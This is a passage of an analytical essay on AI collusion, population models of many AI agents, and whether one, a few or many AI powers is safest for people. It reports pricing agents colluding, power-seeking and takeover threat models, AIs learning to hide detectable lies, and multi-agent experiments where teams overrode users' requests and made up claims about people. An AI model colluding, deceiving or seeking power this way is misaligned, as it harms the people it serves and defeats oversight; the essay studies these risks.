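AI agents' ability to collude also depends on what they can see, consistent with the theory of monitoring. When Keppo and colleagues hid one of two sellers' price history from the other, prices fell from 22% above the competitive level to 7% above it. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, found that agents could keep prices high when they set a price every period and saw a full record of their rivals' prices. Agents that received summaries of their own profits, and updated their pricing only every 25 or 50 periods, moved towards competitive prices. This comparison changed several things at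 once, so it can't show how much of the difference came from information alone.

Larger groups are also more likely to include somebody who won't cooperate. In Lee's experiment, two GPT firms out of four were enough to keep prices from settling. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) cites a result that a single participant can break collusion among pricing algorithms if it follows a "no-regret" strategy, one that does about as well in the long run as the best fixed choice would have. Suppose one AI in ten is disruptive in this way and one is enough to end collusion. A random group of five would then have a 59% chance of containing no disruptive AI, and a random group of fifty would have a 0.5% chance. A large cartel could avoid this by admitting only copies of a model known to collude, but none of these experiments had more than six sellers.

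## When can each actor in a large population be ignored?

Six sellers can watch one another, but in a population model each actor responds only to the average of everyone's actions, and those responses must in turn produce that average. Economists call this a mean-field approximation, a term from physics, where one average force replaces the separate forces of many particles. The approximation can work with a few dozen actors or fail with a billion, depending on how unequal they are and what they can see of one another.

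### Responding to the average

Suppose AI agents rent computing time at a price of m per unit, where m is also the number of units the average agent uses. An agent that uses x units gains

x(10 − m) − x²/2

The last term makes each extra unit less useful than the one before. If the agent takes m as given, its best choice is x = 10 − m. When all agents are alike, x equals m, so m = 5.

This answer is slightly wrong, because an agent's own use is part of the average. With N agents, one more unit raises the price by 1/N, and an agent that allows for this holds back a little. Average use is then

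m = 10/(2 + 1/N)

which is 4 for two agents, 4.76 for ten and 4.998 for a thousand. The mean-field answer is therefore 25% too high with two agents, 5% too high with ten and 0.05% too high with a thousand. For many purposes, ten agents would already be enough.

But these agents are all the same size, decide only once and never find out what the others did. If agents meet repeatedly and can react to one another, each one may still matter even in a much larger population.

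### How one actor in a billion can matter

*When Are Agents Negligible?* (Levine and Pesendorfer, 1995) examines a paradox that arises when actors interact over time. A finite population can behave radically differently from a continuum of actors like Aumann's, and adding more actors doesn't necessarily make the two behave more alike.

*Meanfield approximation of forward-looking population dynamics* (Iijima and Oyama, 2025) gives an example of how this happens. Members of a large population leave at random, after one unit of time on average, and newcomers take their places. Each newcomer decides once and for all whether to contribute to a public good, which for AIs might be a shared defence against hackers. Contributing costs c, and everyone receives a benefit equal to the share of members who contribute.

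In a continuum, nobody contributes. One member's contribution adds nothing to the share and still costs c.

In a finite population, suppose that newcomers can see exactly what everyone is doing, and that they contribute only if every current member does. The first free-rider then ends cooperation. All later newcomers free-ride too, and the share of contributors shrinks as e^(−t) while the old members leave. If r is the rate at which members discount the future, the average payoffs over a member's stay are

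1 − c for contributing, and (1 + r)/(2 + r) for free-riding

so contributing is better if c is less than 1/(2 + r). With r = 0.1 and c = 0.3, a contributor gets 0.70 and a free-rider 0.52.

This condition doesn't depend on population size, so it holds for a billion members as well as for a thousand. Nobody free-rides, because a single free-rider would ruin everything. If the population were modelled as a continuum, one free-rider would leave the share of contributors at exactly 100%, and no newcomer would react.

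Cooperation on these terms requires newcomers to distinguish a billion contributors from 999,999,999. Levine and Pesendorfer show that the paradox disappears if players observe one another's actions with noise, provided the total noise doesn't vanish too quickly as the population grows.

Accidents are a simple source of noise. Suppose 0.1% of contributions fail by accident in a population of a million. About 1,000 will fail, with a standard deviation of about 32. If members gave up at the first failure, they would never cooperate, so suppose they count the missing contributions once and give up only if the number exceeds some limit. A deliberate free-rider changes the outcome only if accidents alone would have brought the count exactly to the limit. The chance of that is at most about 1.3%, whatever the limit. Free-riding saves 0.3 and adds at most about a 1.3% risk of losing a benefit worth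 at most 1, so a member does better by free-riding.

The same example shows why the noise must not vanish too quickly. If accidents were so rare that only one was expected in the whole population, a free-rider's chance of tipping the total over the limit could be as high as 37%, even among a billion members. With a fixed accident rate, the noise shrinks as a share of the population, from 0.03% with 10,000 members to 0.003% with a million, but each member's share shrinks faster, from 0.01% to 0.0001%.

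Iijima and Oyama prove a similar result for members who look ahead and see the population imperfectly, for instance by observing a random sample of it. Their result requires that a small change in the population cause only a proportionally small change in what newcomers are likely to see. In a large enough population, every member's choice is then close to the best it could make if it had no influence on anyone else, so nobody contributes at a personal loss, just as in the continuum.

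The theorem guarantees that some population is large enough but doesn't give a number, and a million may be too few. Suppose each newcomer to a population of a million inspects 100 random members and refuses to contribute after finding a free-rider. A million newcomers arrive during an average member's stay, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of inspecting any particular member. A single free-rider would therefore cause about 100 newcomers to free-ride, and each of them would cause others to do the same.

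### How much does a group need to see?

Some very large groups do cooperate. *Moral Hazard and Repeated Games with Many Agents* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2023) gives the example of the Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers, a government-sanctioned cartel with more than 7,000 members and over 90% of Canadian production. The federation monitors its members' sales closely. Producers who break its rules may have their sugar shacks searched and their syrup impounded, and can ultimately lose their farms. Sugaya and Wolitzky know of no evidence that individual producers comply because they fear a price war.

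Their theorems compare the information available to a group with its size and patience. Let C be the most information that the group's signals can carry in one period about what its members did, and let δ again be the discount factor. If there is some randomness in the result of each member's action, cooperation is impossible when C is much smaller than

(1 − δ)N

For a million AIs that discount the future at 10% a year and interact daily, this comes to about 261 units of information a day. Publishing the exact number of cooperators each day would provide at most ln(1,000,001), or about 14 units, because that number has 1,000,001 possible values. This would probably be far too little.

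Spot checks work better. If inspectors check M randomly chosen members each period and learn the exact outcomes of those members' actions, members can sustain cooperation when M is much larger than (1 − δ)N·ln N. In the same example, this expression equals about 3,600 checks a day, or 0.4% of the population. The theorems don't specify how much larger M must be, so these figures are only rough guides.

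The penalties also have to target the offender. With collective punishments alone, members' patience would have to grow almost exponentially with group size. This is a serious problem for the cartels of thousands that seemed possible with daily checks, because they relied on perfect observation and a collective threat.

*When Are Nonanonymous Players Negligible?* (Fudenberg, Levine and Pesendorfer, 1998) studies a single large player that can observe each of many small players separately. The results approach those of a continuum if the observations are noisy and the number of actions the large player controls stays bounded as the number of small players grows. A government that sets one tax rate for everybody meets the second condition, but one that chooses a separate reward or penalty for each citizen doesn't, because its options multiply with the population. A dominant AI might well be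 able to deal with a billion small AIs individually, so this theorem would give no assurance that it could ignore each one.

Privacy rules can have the opposite effect. "Folk theorems" show that patient players can sustain almost any outcome, including cooperation, by rewarding and punishing past behaviour. *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (2014) shows that these theorems often have little force in large games where the signals satisfy differential privacy, a mathematical standard under which published information reveals very little about any individual. A rule that hid individual AIs' transactions to protect their owners could therefore also protect cheats.

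Anonymity can prevent cooperation even if everyone's actions are visible. *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020) models a population in which some players always defect and nobody knows exactly how many. A rational player who defects looks like one more of them. If the expected number of committed defectors is 1,000, an extra defection changes the probability of any collective response by at most about 1.3%, the same figure as with the accidents. In a large population of anonymous, randomly matched players, almost everyone then defects, however patient they are. Records that tie each AI to its past conduct would avoid this problem, as long as an AI couldn't return under a new name.

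### Oblivious equilibrium

Even firms that aren't trying to collude must decide how closely to track their competitors. *Markov Perfect Industry Dynamics with Many Firms* (Weintraub, Benkard and Van Roy, 2008) models an industry in which firms enter, invest in quality and eventually leave. The results of investment are uncertain, so some firms get ahead by luck.

In the exact solution, a Markov perfect equilibrium, each firm takes account of its own quality and the number of rivals at every quality level. This quickly becomes unmanageable, because an industry of just 20 firms with 40 possible quality levels has quadrillions of states.

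Weintraub and colleagues propose an "oblivious equilibrium" instead. Each firm considers only its own quality and the long-run average state of the industry, and ignores its rivals' current positions. If there are many firms and their luck is independent, gains and losses roughly cancel out, so the industry stays close to its average state. They judge the approximation by how much a firm could gain by switching to the best strategy that tracks its rivals.

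Even in an industry with many firms, a firm can gain a lot by paying attention to a particular rival. Weintraub and colleagues give the example of Microsoft. A software company that ignored Microsoft would do badly, however many other software companies there were. Their theorem therefore includes a "light-tail" condition on firm sizes.

Let g(x) be the largest proportional effect on any firm's profit, per unit of change, when the fraction of firms at quality level x changes slightly. It usually increases with x, because better firms take more business from their rivals. The condition is that for any small number ε, there is a quality level z for which

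E[g(x); x > z] ≤ ε

in markets of every size. The left-hand side is the average of g(x) over all firms, with firms at or below z counted as zero. In other words, very large firms must be so rare that their combined influence is negligible, and this must remain true as the market grows.

In a standard model of consumer choice with price competition, the condition holds if the average firm size stays below some fixed limit. Sizes can still be quite unequal. For example, a log-normal distribution, which has a long upper tail, meets the condition if its parameters stay bounded. A Pareto distribution with parameter one, in which the share of firms larger than S falls in proportion to 1/S, fails the condition because its tail is so heavy that it has no finite average.

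The theorem is about markets that grow without limit, so it doesn't establish whether the approximation is good with 50 firms. In *Computational Methods for Oblivious Equilibrium*, Weintraub, Benkard and Van Roy (2010) showed how to put an upper bound on the error in any particular case. They found that the approximation is often good with hundreds of firms and sometimes with tens. Their algorithm usually takes less than a minute, even with thousands of firms.

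The number of firms needed for the approximation to work well varies enormously. In one example from the 2008 paper, the approximation worked well even though the four largest firms had nearly the whole market, but in another it worked badly until there were more than a thousand firms. The number depends partly on how strongly firms affect one another. If g is small for every firm, even a very large firm has little effect on other firms' profits.

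This doesn't rule out collusion among tens of firms. Oblivious firms don't track their rivals' current actions, so they can't punish anyone for breaking an agreement, and the method excludes such agreements by assumption. Selten's line between few and many depends on whether firms form a cartel. It usually takes many more firms than that before those already competing can ignore one another's current actions, which is the question oblivious equilibrium addresses.

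### Why a million actors may not average out

The economist Xavier Gabaix made a related argument about economies, often called the "granular" hypothesis. If a few firms are large enough, their individual successes and failures don't cancel out, so they move the whole economy.

Suppose each actor's output varies independently by a typical percentage σ. If H is the sum of squared shares, total output varies by

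σ√H

With N equal actors, H is 1/N, so the total varies by σ/√N. For a million actors, that is 0.1% of σ.

If the actors' sizes follow Zipf's law, the second-largest is half as big as the largest, the third-largest is a third as big, and so on. The largest actor's share is then about 1/(ln N + 0.58), and the total's variation shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/ln N. For a million actors, 1/ln N is about 7%, and calculating the variation exactly from the squared shares gives 8.9% of σ.

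| One million actors | Equal sizes | Zipf's law |
|---|---|---|
| Largest actor's share | 0.0001% | 6.9% |
| Share of the 100 largest | 0.01% | 36% |
| Effective number of actors | 1,000,000 | 126 |
| Variation in the total if each actor varies by 10% | 0.01% | 0.9% |

If actors' sizes follow Zipf's law, adding more actors reduces the variation very little. Going from a million actors to a trillion would cut it only by about half, while with equal sizes it would fall to a thousandth of its earlier level.

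*Industry dynamics* (Weintraub, Benkard and Van Roy, 2011) reports Gabaix's finding that movements of the 100 largest American firms appear to explain about a third of the variation in US output. That leaves about two-thirds for other causes, including shocks that hit all firms at once.

Such common shocks are a separate problem from size. If a million equal AIs had a correlation of 0.4, roughly the figure implied by one test of language models' shared errors, the total would vary by 63% of σ, and adding more AIs would barely reduce that. Each AI could still ignore every other individual, but it couldn't assume that the average would stay constant. Weintraub and colleagues (2010) address this case by extending oblivious equilibrium to shocks that affect a whole industry, such as business cycles.

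### A few giants beside a crowd

When firms are unequal in size, the model needs a different change. In *Oblivious Equilibrium for Concentrated Industries* (Benkard, Jeziorski and Weintraub, 2015), every firm keeps track of a few "dominant" firms but does not track the rest individually. This partially oblivious equilibrium is a dynamic counterpart to Aumann's mixed model.

It is also far easier to compute than the exact solution. With three dominant firms and 40 quality levels, each firm must consider 64,000 combinations of the dominant firms' qualities instead of quadrillions of industry states. In a 2013 version of the paper, Benkard and colleagues reported that the results were often close to the exact equilibrium in realistic concentrated industries, even where those of the fully oblivious version were not.

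A list of dominant actors can go out of date quickly if AI progress is fast. Suppose a small developer has 0.1% of the world's AI capacity, and its strength relative to everyone else doubles every two weeks. It would have 10% after about three months. A model that treated it as part of the crowd would not show its rise until other actors were already reacting to it.

### Choosing a model

These results suggest four tests for whether a population model is good enough. The first three come fairly directly from the economics.

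| Test | A population model is enough if | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Largest share | No actor's choices noticeably move the average | Model the largest actors individually and the rest as a population |
| Independence of behaviour | Individual quirks and errors cancel out | Keep the population model but add shared shocks |
| Observability of individuals | Nobody can pick out one actor's conduct and respond to it | Use a repeated game with reputations and penalties |
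| Outsized harm | The damage an actor can do is in proportion to its size | Model the worst actors as well as the average one |

The fourth test matters because an average can hide a rare disaster. Suppose each of ten million AIs has a one in ten million chance per year of doing something that harms everybody, such as releasing an engineered virus. The chance that at least one does so is 63% a year, although a model of the average AI would show almost perfect behaviour. The closest result in this economic literature concerns a few committed defectors, but they do damage by undermining cooperation, and none is especially destructive alone.

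None of these economists was writing about AI powers, so their tests can be applied to AI only by analogy. The table below applies them to three hypothetical worlds. In the second, three giants each have 25% of AI capacity, and a billion small AIs share the remaining 25%. In the third, ten million AIs of equal size each have a different owner.

| Test | Three rival states with one AI each | Three giants and a billion small AIs | Ten million equal AIs |
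|---|---|---|---|
| Largest share | About a third | 25% | 0.00001% |
| Independence of behaviour | Too few actors to average out | Doubtful if the small AIs run the giants' models | Doubtful if they share a few base models |
| Observability of individuals | High | High for the giants, uncertain for the rest | Depends on records and stable identities |
| Outsized harm | Likely from any of them | Likely from the giants, possible from the rest | Possible |
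| Suitable model | Game-theoretic | Game among the giants, with a population around them | Population, with shared shocks and rare disasters |

In the first world, the three players can reason about one another directly, so no approximation is needed. In the second, each giant has to predict how the other two will respond and how the crowd will respond to all three. A small AI has to track the giants and the crowd's average behavior, but not any other individual small AI. AI in 2026 looks most like the second world, with a few leading developers and many smaller users of computing power.

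A population model could account for most of what happens only in the third world, and even there its usefulness depends on more than the number of AIs. If the AIs kept permanent, public records of their dealings, each could face penalties for its own conduct, and cooperation of the maple-syrup kind would become possible. If most of them ran one company's model and that company could change their behaviour with an update, the company would be a giant even if the AIs had many different owners.

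Equal size is also a strong assumption. If the capacities of the ten million AIs followed Zipf's law, the largest AI would have 6% of the total and the effective number of actors would be about 170. The others would then have good reason to watch the largest few, and the third world would need the same kind of model as the second.

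## Is one AI power, a few or many safest for people?

The safest number of AI powers depends on how likely each AI is to have goals that suit people, and on how much harm a bad one could do. Two people who agree about how AIs would compete could still disagree about whether one power or many would be safer, if one expects most AIs to be friendly and the other expects almost none to be.

### The case for and against a single power

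Bostrom thinks a good singleton could solve problems that may be unsolvable while several independent powers remain. One is arms races, which are expensive even in peacetime and could end in extinction. Another is a race to colonise space, which could be just as wasteful. Bostrom cites a model by Robin Hanson in which competing colonists use up the resources they are racing to claim unless a singleton stops them.

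A singleton could also change which traits help AIs grow. In the earlier example, unfriendly AIs grew 10% per period, while friendly AIs grew 9% because they spent a tenth of their surplus on people. If a singleton taxed away a tenth of the unfriendly AIs' surplus, both would grow at 9%. If states created a singleton before anyone had a decisive advantage, it might also share the benefits of AI more equally than the winner of a race would.

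One argument against a singleton is that its failures would be harder to correct. If a single state adopts a ruinous system, competitors may overtake it, foreign armies may intervene, its people may emigrate, and better ideas may reach it from abroad. A bad singleton would face none of these pressures, and the whole civilisation would go bad with it. Bostrom adds that trying to create a singleton by force could be dangerous if the opposing powers were strong.

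A good singleton could lower the risk of stagnation by keeping a variety of societies within its borders. But this wouldn't protect against a singleton with bad goals, which would have little reason to preserve societies that might reform it.

### If each AI has a one-in-ten chance of being aligned

In a draft posted to the EA Forum, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein compare one superintelligence with many. They assume that every AI seeks power, and imagine that each has a 10% chance of being aligned, meaning that its values match humanity's. If one AI defeats all the others, people have roughly a 10% chance of a good outcome. If a large number survive, about 10% of them will almost certainly be aligned. With 100 AIs, the aligned share would usually be between 4% and 16%, and with a million it would be very close to 10%.

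Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer the large population, because people would have at least some powerful advocates. Whether that is better depends on how many advocates people need. The table gives the chance of a good outcome under three requirements, assuming each AI's alignment is independent of the others'.

| A good outcome requires | One AI | Three AIs | Ten AIs | A million AIs |
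|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one aligned AI | 10% | 27% | 65% | Almost 100% |
| An aligned majority | 10% | 2.8% | 0.01% | Almost 0% |
| No misaligned AIs | 10% | 0.1% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |

Relying on a single AI is a gamble, while a large population makes the outcome nearly certain. A large population is almost sure to be safe if the aligned share that people need is smaller than each AI's chance of being aligned, and almost sure to be unsafe if that share is bigger. In the second case, a single AI at least offers a chance of safety. Preferring many AIs in this example is therefore a bet that it is enough for a tenth of them to be aligned.

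With better alignment, having more AIs would make an aligned majority more likely. If each AI had a 90% chance of being aligned, three AIs would have an aligned majority 97% of the time, and a million almost always would. But the chance that all were aligned would still fall, from 90% with one AI to 73% with three and almost zero with a million.

How large an aligned share people need depends on how hard it is to contain the rest. Suppose defenders need k units of capacity to stop each unit of attacking capacity. If all the misaligned AIs attack together, an aligned share a can hold them off only if

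a ≥ k(1 − a)

If aligned AIs have 10% of capacity and the misaligned ones act together, the aligned AIs can hold them off only if defence takes at most one-ninth as much capacity as attack. The aligned AIs' position is much better if the misaligned ones have different goals. If there are 90 misaligned factions with 1% of capacity each and only one attacks, the aligned AIs can stop it even when defence takes ten times as much capacity as attack. Other factions might help, since they would also lose if a rival took over. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein make the related point that people might keep some influence as members of a coalition, as small states do.

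But some attacks can't be contained. If one AI in a million can release a virus that kills everyone, the last row of the table applies, and adding AIs only makes disaster more likely.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's biggest worry about a world of many superintelligences is war, because it could kill people even if a good number of the AIs were on humanity's side. Suppose that having a tenth of the AIs aligned would keep people safe half the time without a ruinous war, and that such a war would always be fatal. Many AIs would then be safer than a single AI with a one-in-ten chance of being aligned, as long as the chance of war was below 80%. They accept that a single AI would be the better choice if the risk of lasting conflict were high enough.

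Having a few rival AIs is in some ways the most awkward case. If each of three AIs has an independent 10% chance of being aligned, people have a 27% chance of at least one ally, but a 99.9% chance of facing at least one misaligned AI that may control a third of the world's capacity. Rivals that race also tend to skimp on safety. If racing cut each AI's chance of being aligned to 3%, the chance of at least one ally among the three would fall to about 9%, slightly below the 10% for a single AI developed without a race. But a singleton that won such a race would also have only a 3% chance of being aligned, because it would have skimped on safety too.

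### When AIs fail together

All these figures assume that each AI's alignment is independent of the others', which is doubtful because developers use similar methods and data. If instead there is a probability r that all the AIs are aligned or misaligned together, and otherwise each turns out independently, the chance that none is aligned in a large population is 0.9r.

If r is 0.4, people would have no aligned AIs 36% of the time and only aligned AIs 4% of the time. The other 60% of the time, a tenth of the AIs would be aligned. If r is 1, a million AIs give people the same odds as one. One test of language models' shared errors implied an r of roughly 0.4. Nobody has measured the equivalent for alignment, which could be higher because a flaw in a standard training method would affect every AI trained with it.

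AIs that start out different may also become more alike. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026) reports that copying was the most common way in which agents' decisions came to depend on one another when the agents generated their own interactions. If bad behaviour spreads by copying, a misaligned tenth of AIs could become a larger share without any new AIs being added.

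Alignment with an owner is also different from alignment with humanity, because AIs that each served their owner faithfully could together harm all the owners. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024) analyses games in which each person delegates decisions to an agent, and shows that perfect control over the agents is not enough to give people good outcomes. Even if the agents' preferences are also very similar, a game can have a single Nash equilibrium that is far worse for the people than what they could have had.

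### Can people learn from failures?

A world with many AIs may also be safer because, if no AI can take over by itself, people can watch one fail, work out why and build a better one. Developers learned to train today's chatbots largely by trial and error on weaker models.

Suppose developers get five attempts. The first has a 10% chance of producing an aligned AI, and each failure teaches them enough to raise the next attempt's chance by ten percentage points. If failures are never fatal, they have an 85% chance of succeeding at least once. If one failure in ten is fatal, the chance falls to 68%, and if half are, it falls to 28%. With a singleton, every failure is fatal, so the chance is only the first attempt's 10%. The benefit of many AIs therefore comes mostly from surviving the early failures, and disappears if those failures can do irreversible damage.

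*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) gives several reasons why developers might not learn enough even from harmless failures. Noticing a problem is easier than solving it. Training that punishes an AI for lying may teach it only to avoid lies that people can detect. More capable AIs will also be better at predicting what gets them caught, so visible failures could become rarer while the underlying problem remains. And some developers may continue despite known problems. Similarly, scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus on climate change in the 1980s, but emissions are still a problem.

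Carlsmith also argues that people could be unsafe even if no single AI rules the world. No single human or institution governs the planet, yet chimpanzees have almost no say in what happens to them. People could be in the same position among AIs that compete and bargain with one another. Carlsmith considers people's position tenuous if nearly all the most capable AIs seek power in ways that nobody intended and also drive most scientific and economic growth. Competition could push people aside even if the AIs did not seek power.

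This argument is strong against the claim that a balance of power is enough to keep people safe. It is weaker against the claim that a balance helps, because Carlsmith expects misaligned AIs to face opposition from better defences, aligned AIs and one another. Chimpanzees had no equivalent of aligned AIs, since no humans as capable as the rest were working for them.

### Two attempts to weigh the risks

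*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay written for the Foresight Institute, uses "unipolar" for worlds in which one organisation controls AGI and "multipolar" for a wide range of more decentralised ones. It lists the multipolar risks as the spread of dangerous technology, constant takeover attempts, coordination failures, and the United States losing its chance to spread Enlightenment values. Its list of unipolar risks is longer. A single organisation might lock in values that much of the world rejects, stop innovating, or attract ruthless people who want to run it. It would also test its AIs less thoroughly than a whole industry would, so a deceptive AI could fool it more easily.

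Another of these risks arises before any singleton exists. Rival powers might attack first if they merely believed that somebody was about to take over. Moving toward a singleton could therefore cause a war, even if the singleton would prevent war once it existed.

The essay claims only that multipolar worlds may be the lesser evil and deserve more attention, not that they are better or more likely. It suggests ways to make them safer, such as AI representatives that negotiate for people and can read one another's code before making an agreement. The length of the two lists proves little, however, because one risk of extinction could outweigh any number of other risks.

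*Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* puts numbers on a similar comparison, but the powers it considers are nations. It calls an outcome unipolar if one nation gains a decisive strategic advantage and uses it to control the future. The author estimates a two-thirds chance that the leading project will aim for a unipolar outcome and, if it does, only a one-in-four chance of avoiding catastrophe, partly because secrecy and haste leave little room for safety work. The author gives a one-third chance that the project will aim for a multipolar outcome, with a three-in-four chance of avoiding catastrophe if it does. These estimates imply a 17% chance of a unipolar outcome, 25% for a multipolar one and 58% for catastrophe.

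If the leading project always aimed for a multipolar outcome and its odds stayed the same, the risk of catastrophe would fall to 25%. The odds probably wouldn't stay the same, because nations are more likely to share power when they already trust one another, and those situations are safer to begin with.

The estimates are also little help in judging whether one AI is safer than many. In the first of the author's multipolar stories, the nuclear powers put all frontier AI development in one complex and build a single superintelligence that serves all their governments. The author counts this as multipolar because no nation dominates, but it could well be a singleton by Bostrom's definition. On this reading, the author favours countries sharing control over AI, which is compatible with having only one AI at the top.

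Each kind of world reduces some risks and increases others.

| Risk to people | One power | A few rivals | A diluted population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad goals | One failure ruins everything | Rivals may contain a bad power, but it will be large | Some bad AIs are almost certain, and the others have to contain them |
| War | Unlikely once the power is secure, more likely while it forms | Each side can do enormous damage | Many smaller conflicts, unless AIs form blocs |
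| Haste | Ends when nobody is left to race | High if the race is close | High if reckless developers do better and others copy them |
| Misuse of dangerous technology | One gatekeeper, which may itself be the abuser | A few gatekeepers | Possibly no gatekeeper |
| Lasting mistakes | No outside correction | Rivals can overtake or intervene | Trial and error, unless all the AIs share the mistake |
| People losing their influence | Depends on the power's goals | Depends on whether the powers still need people | Competition favours AIs that spend nothing on people |

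Some measures against one of these risks make another worse. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), an essay on how the arrival of AGI could go badly, describes a tension between control and distribution. A ban on powerful open-weight models, for example, would limit how many people can get dangerous tools but leave more power with the companies that own closed models.

### How groups of today's agents behave

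Experiments can test whether well-behaved AIs make a well-behaved group, though they can't yet compare worlds with one, a few or many AI powers. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* argues that they often don't, because a group can lack safety properties that its members have and gain dangerous capabilities that none of them has alone. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that AI teams behaved less ethically than single models across 12 tasks.

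Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues followed this up in *Aligning AI Teams* (November 2026) by looking for the cause. On two software tasks, they compared one agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers that all ran the same Claude model. In one task, the agents built a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient, but it couldn't do both. Treating 27 of the 100 test patients at $4,000 each and discharging the rest at $500 each would already cost $1,445 on average, so the agents had to choose between missing more cases and spending more.

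With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and at most about 5 for the remaining two. The second task was to build a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation. On that task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. Srinivasan and colleagues ran most combinations of model and team design about 30 times, so chance is unlikely to explain the largest gaps. The results gave no sign that more capable models reliably make safer teams.

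Much of the sepsis gap seems to come from diffusion of responsibility, in which each team member leaves a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it missed patients, and to fix it if they did notice. Controlling for these three behaviours reduced the average gap across all five models from 24 points to 4. This suggests that the behaviours caused much of the gap but doesn't prove it, because the researchers observed the behaviours rather than assigning them. The same explanation worked less well for the news recommender.

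Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The best remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification and give one programmer the authority to fix safety problems anywhere in the project.

The agents in those teams shared a goal. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave each agent a different user to serve, which is closer to a world with many owners. They built 77 scenarios in four settings where users compete for something scarce, and tested up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba's Qwen family. In each scenario, they compared a team of separate agents with one coordinator that served all the users. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 5 in three settings. The first two scores are shares of the best achievable result, and the clinic score is the share of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without anyone else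 losing theirs.

| What users share | One coordinator | One agent per user | One agent per user, with the best remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | 64% | 30% | Above the coordinator with 4 or 8 users, but not with 16 |
| A queue for software changes | 92% | 81% | 97% |
| A clinic's calendar | 84.3% | 70.5% | 95.3% |

In the fourth setting, where personal assistants arranged group meals and trips, the coordinator honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did. At least one agent overrode such a request in 65% to 77% of team runs, depending on the model. Claude agents also made up claims about people in more than half of their team runs, according to an AI judge whose ratings the researchers had not checked against human judgement.

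Larger groups did worse partly because many agents did nothing. As teams sharing a computing budget grew from four to sixteen agents, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. More communication didn't always help. In the clinic, Opus 5 agents that could share only notes and the calendar succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 70% for agents that could also send messages.

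The remedies, which differed by setting, included a team leader who ranked jobs by value, clearer booking rules, and a check that stopped assistants from ordering before they had read their messages. These results show that separate agents can recover much of the benefit of central control without handing every decision to one AI. They don't show that a well-organised team beats a coordinator, because the teams received extra help that the coordinators did not.

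Some evidence on groups is more reassuring. *Avalon-M1* (2026) trained a model by rewarding the whole group's performance, then tested it for harmful behaviour. None of the agents took control from humans or joined a cyberattack, and at least 99% of those playing engineers refused to sign a falsified safety report. However, the paper warns that more capable groups might seize resources, since larger groups perform better. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* found that teams tend to average expert and non-expert opinions, which hurts their performance but makes it harder for a hostile member to mislead them.

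### How much of this applies to whole societies?

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara and colleagues told the coordinator to serve every user, which made it a benevolent singleton by design. The study is therefore evidence for the advantage Bostrom sees in a singleton, its ability to coordinate, but not about the disadvantage. A fair test of one power against many would also need coordinators that served only themselves.

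The groups were also far smaller than a society, with at most twelve agents in one study and 52 in the other. Each team ran on a single model, so its members probably shared more blind spots than a mixed population would. No agent could copy itself, go bankrupt or drive another out of business, so neither study tested the slow effects of selection.

Longer simulations might not settle the question either, because language models may act out the story in their instructions. *Same Method, Different Task* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents were told that they shared a limited resource. Claude agents limited their use of it until they went bankrupt, although one agent's use had no effect on the others. The result comes from a single environment, but it is a reason to be cautious in interpreting both selfish and cooperative behaviour in simulated societies.

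Real transactions avoid part of that problem. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes Anthropic's Project Deal, in which Claude agents bought and sold real goods for 69 employees for a week and closed 186 deals. People with stronger models got better results, and those with weaker ones didn't notice. In a large population of loyal agents, people's welfare could depend heavily on whose agent was better, even if no agent misbehaved.

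The remedies may be harder to apply outside the experiments than the failures are to reproduce. In the experiments, researchers could appoint a leader, write rules or change the platform. A singleton could do the same for the AIs beneath it, but rival powers would first have to agree on who had that authority, and ten million separate owners might have no such authority to turn to.
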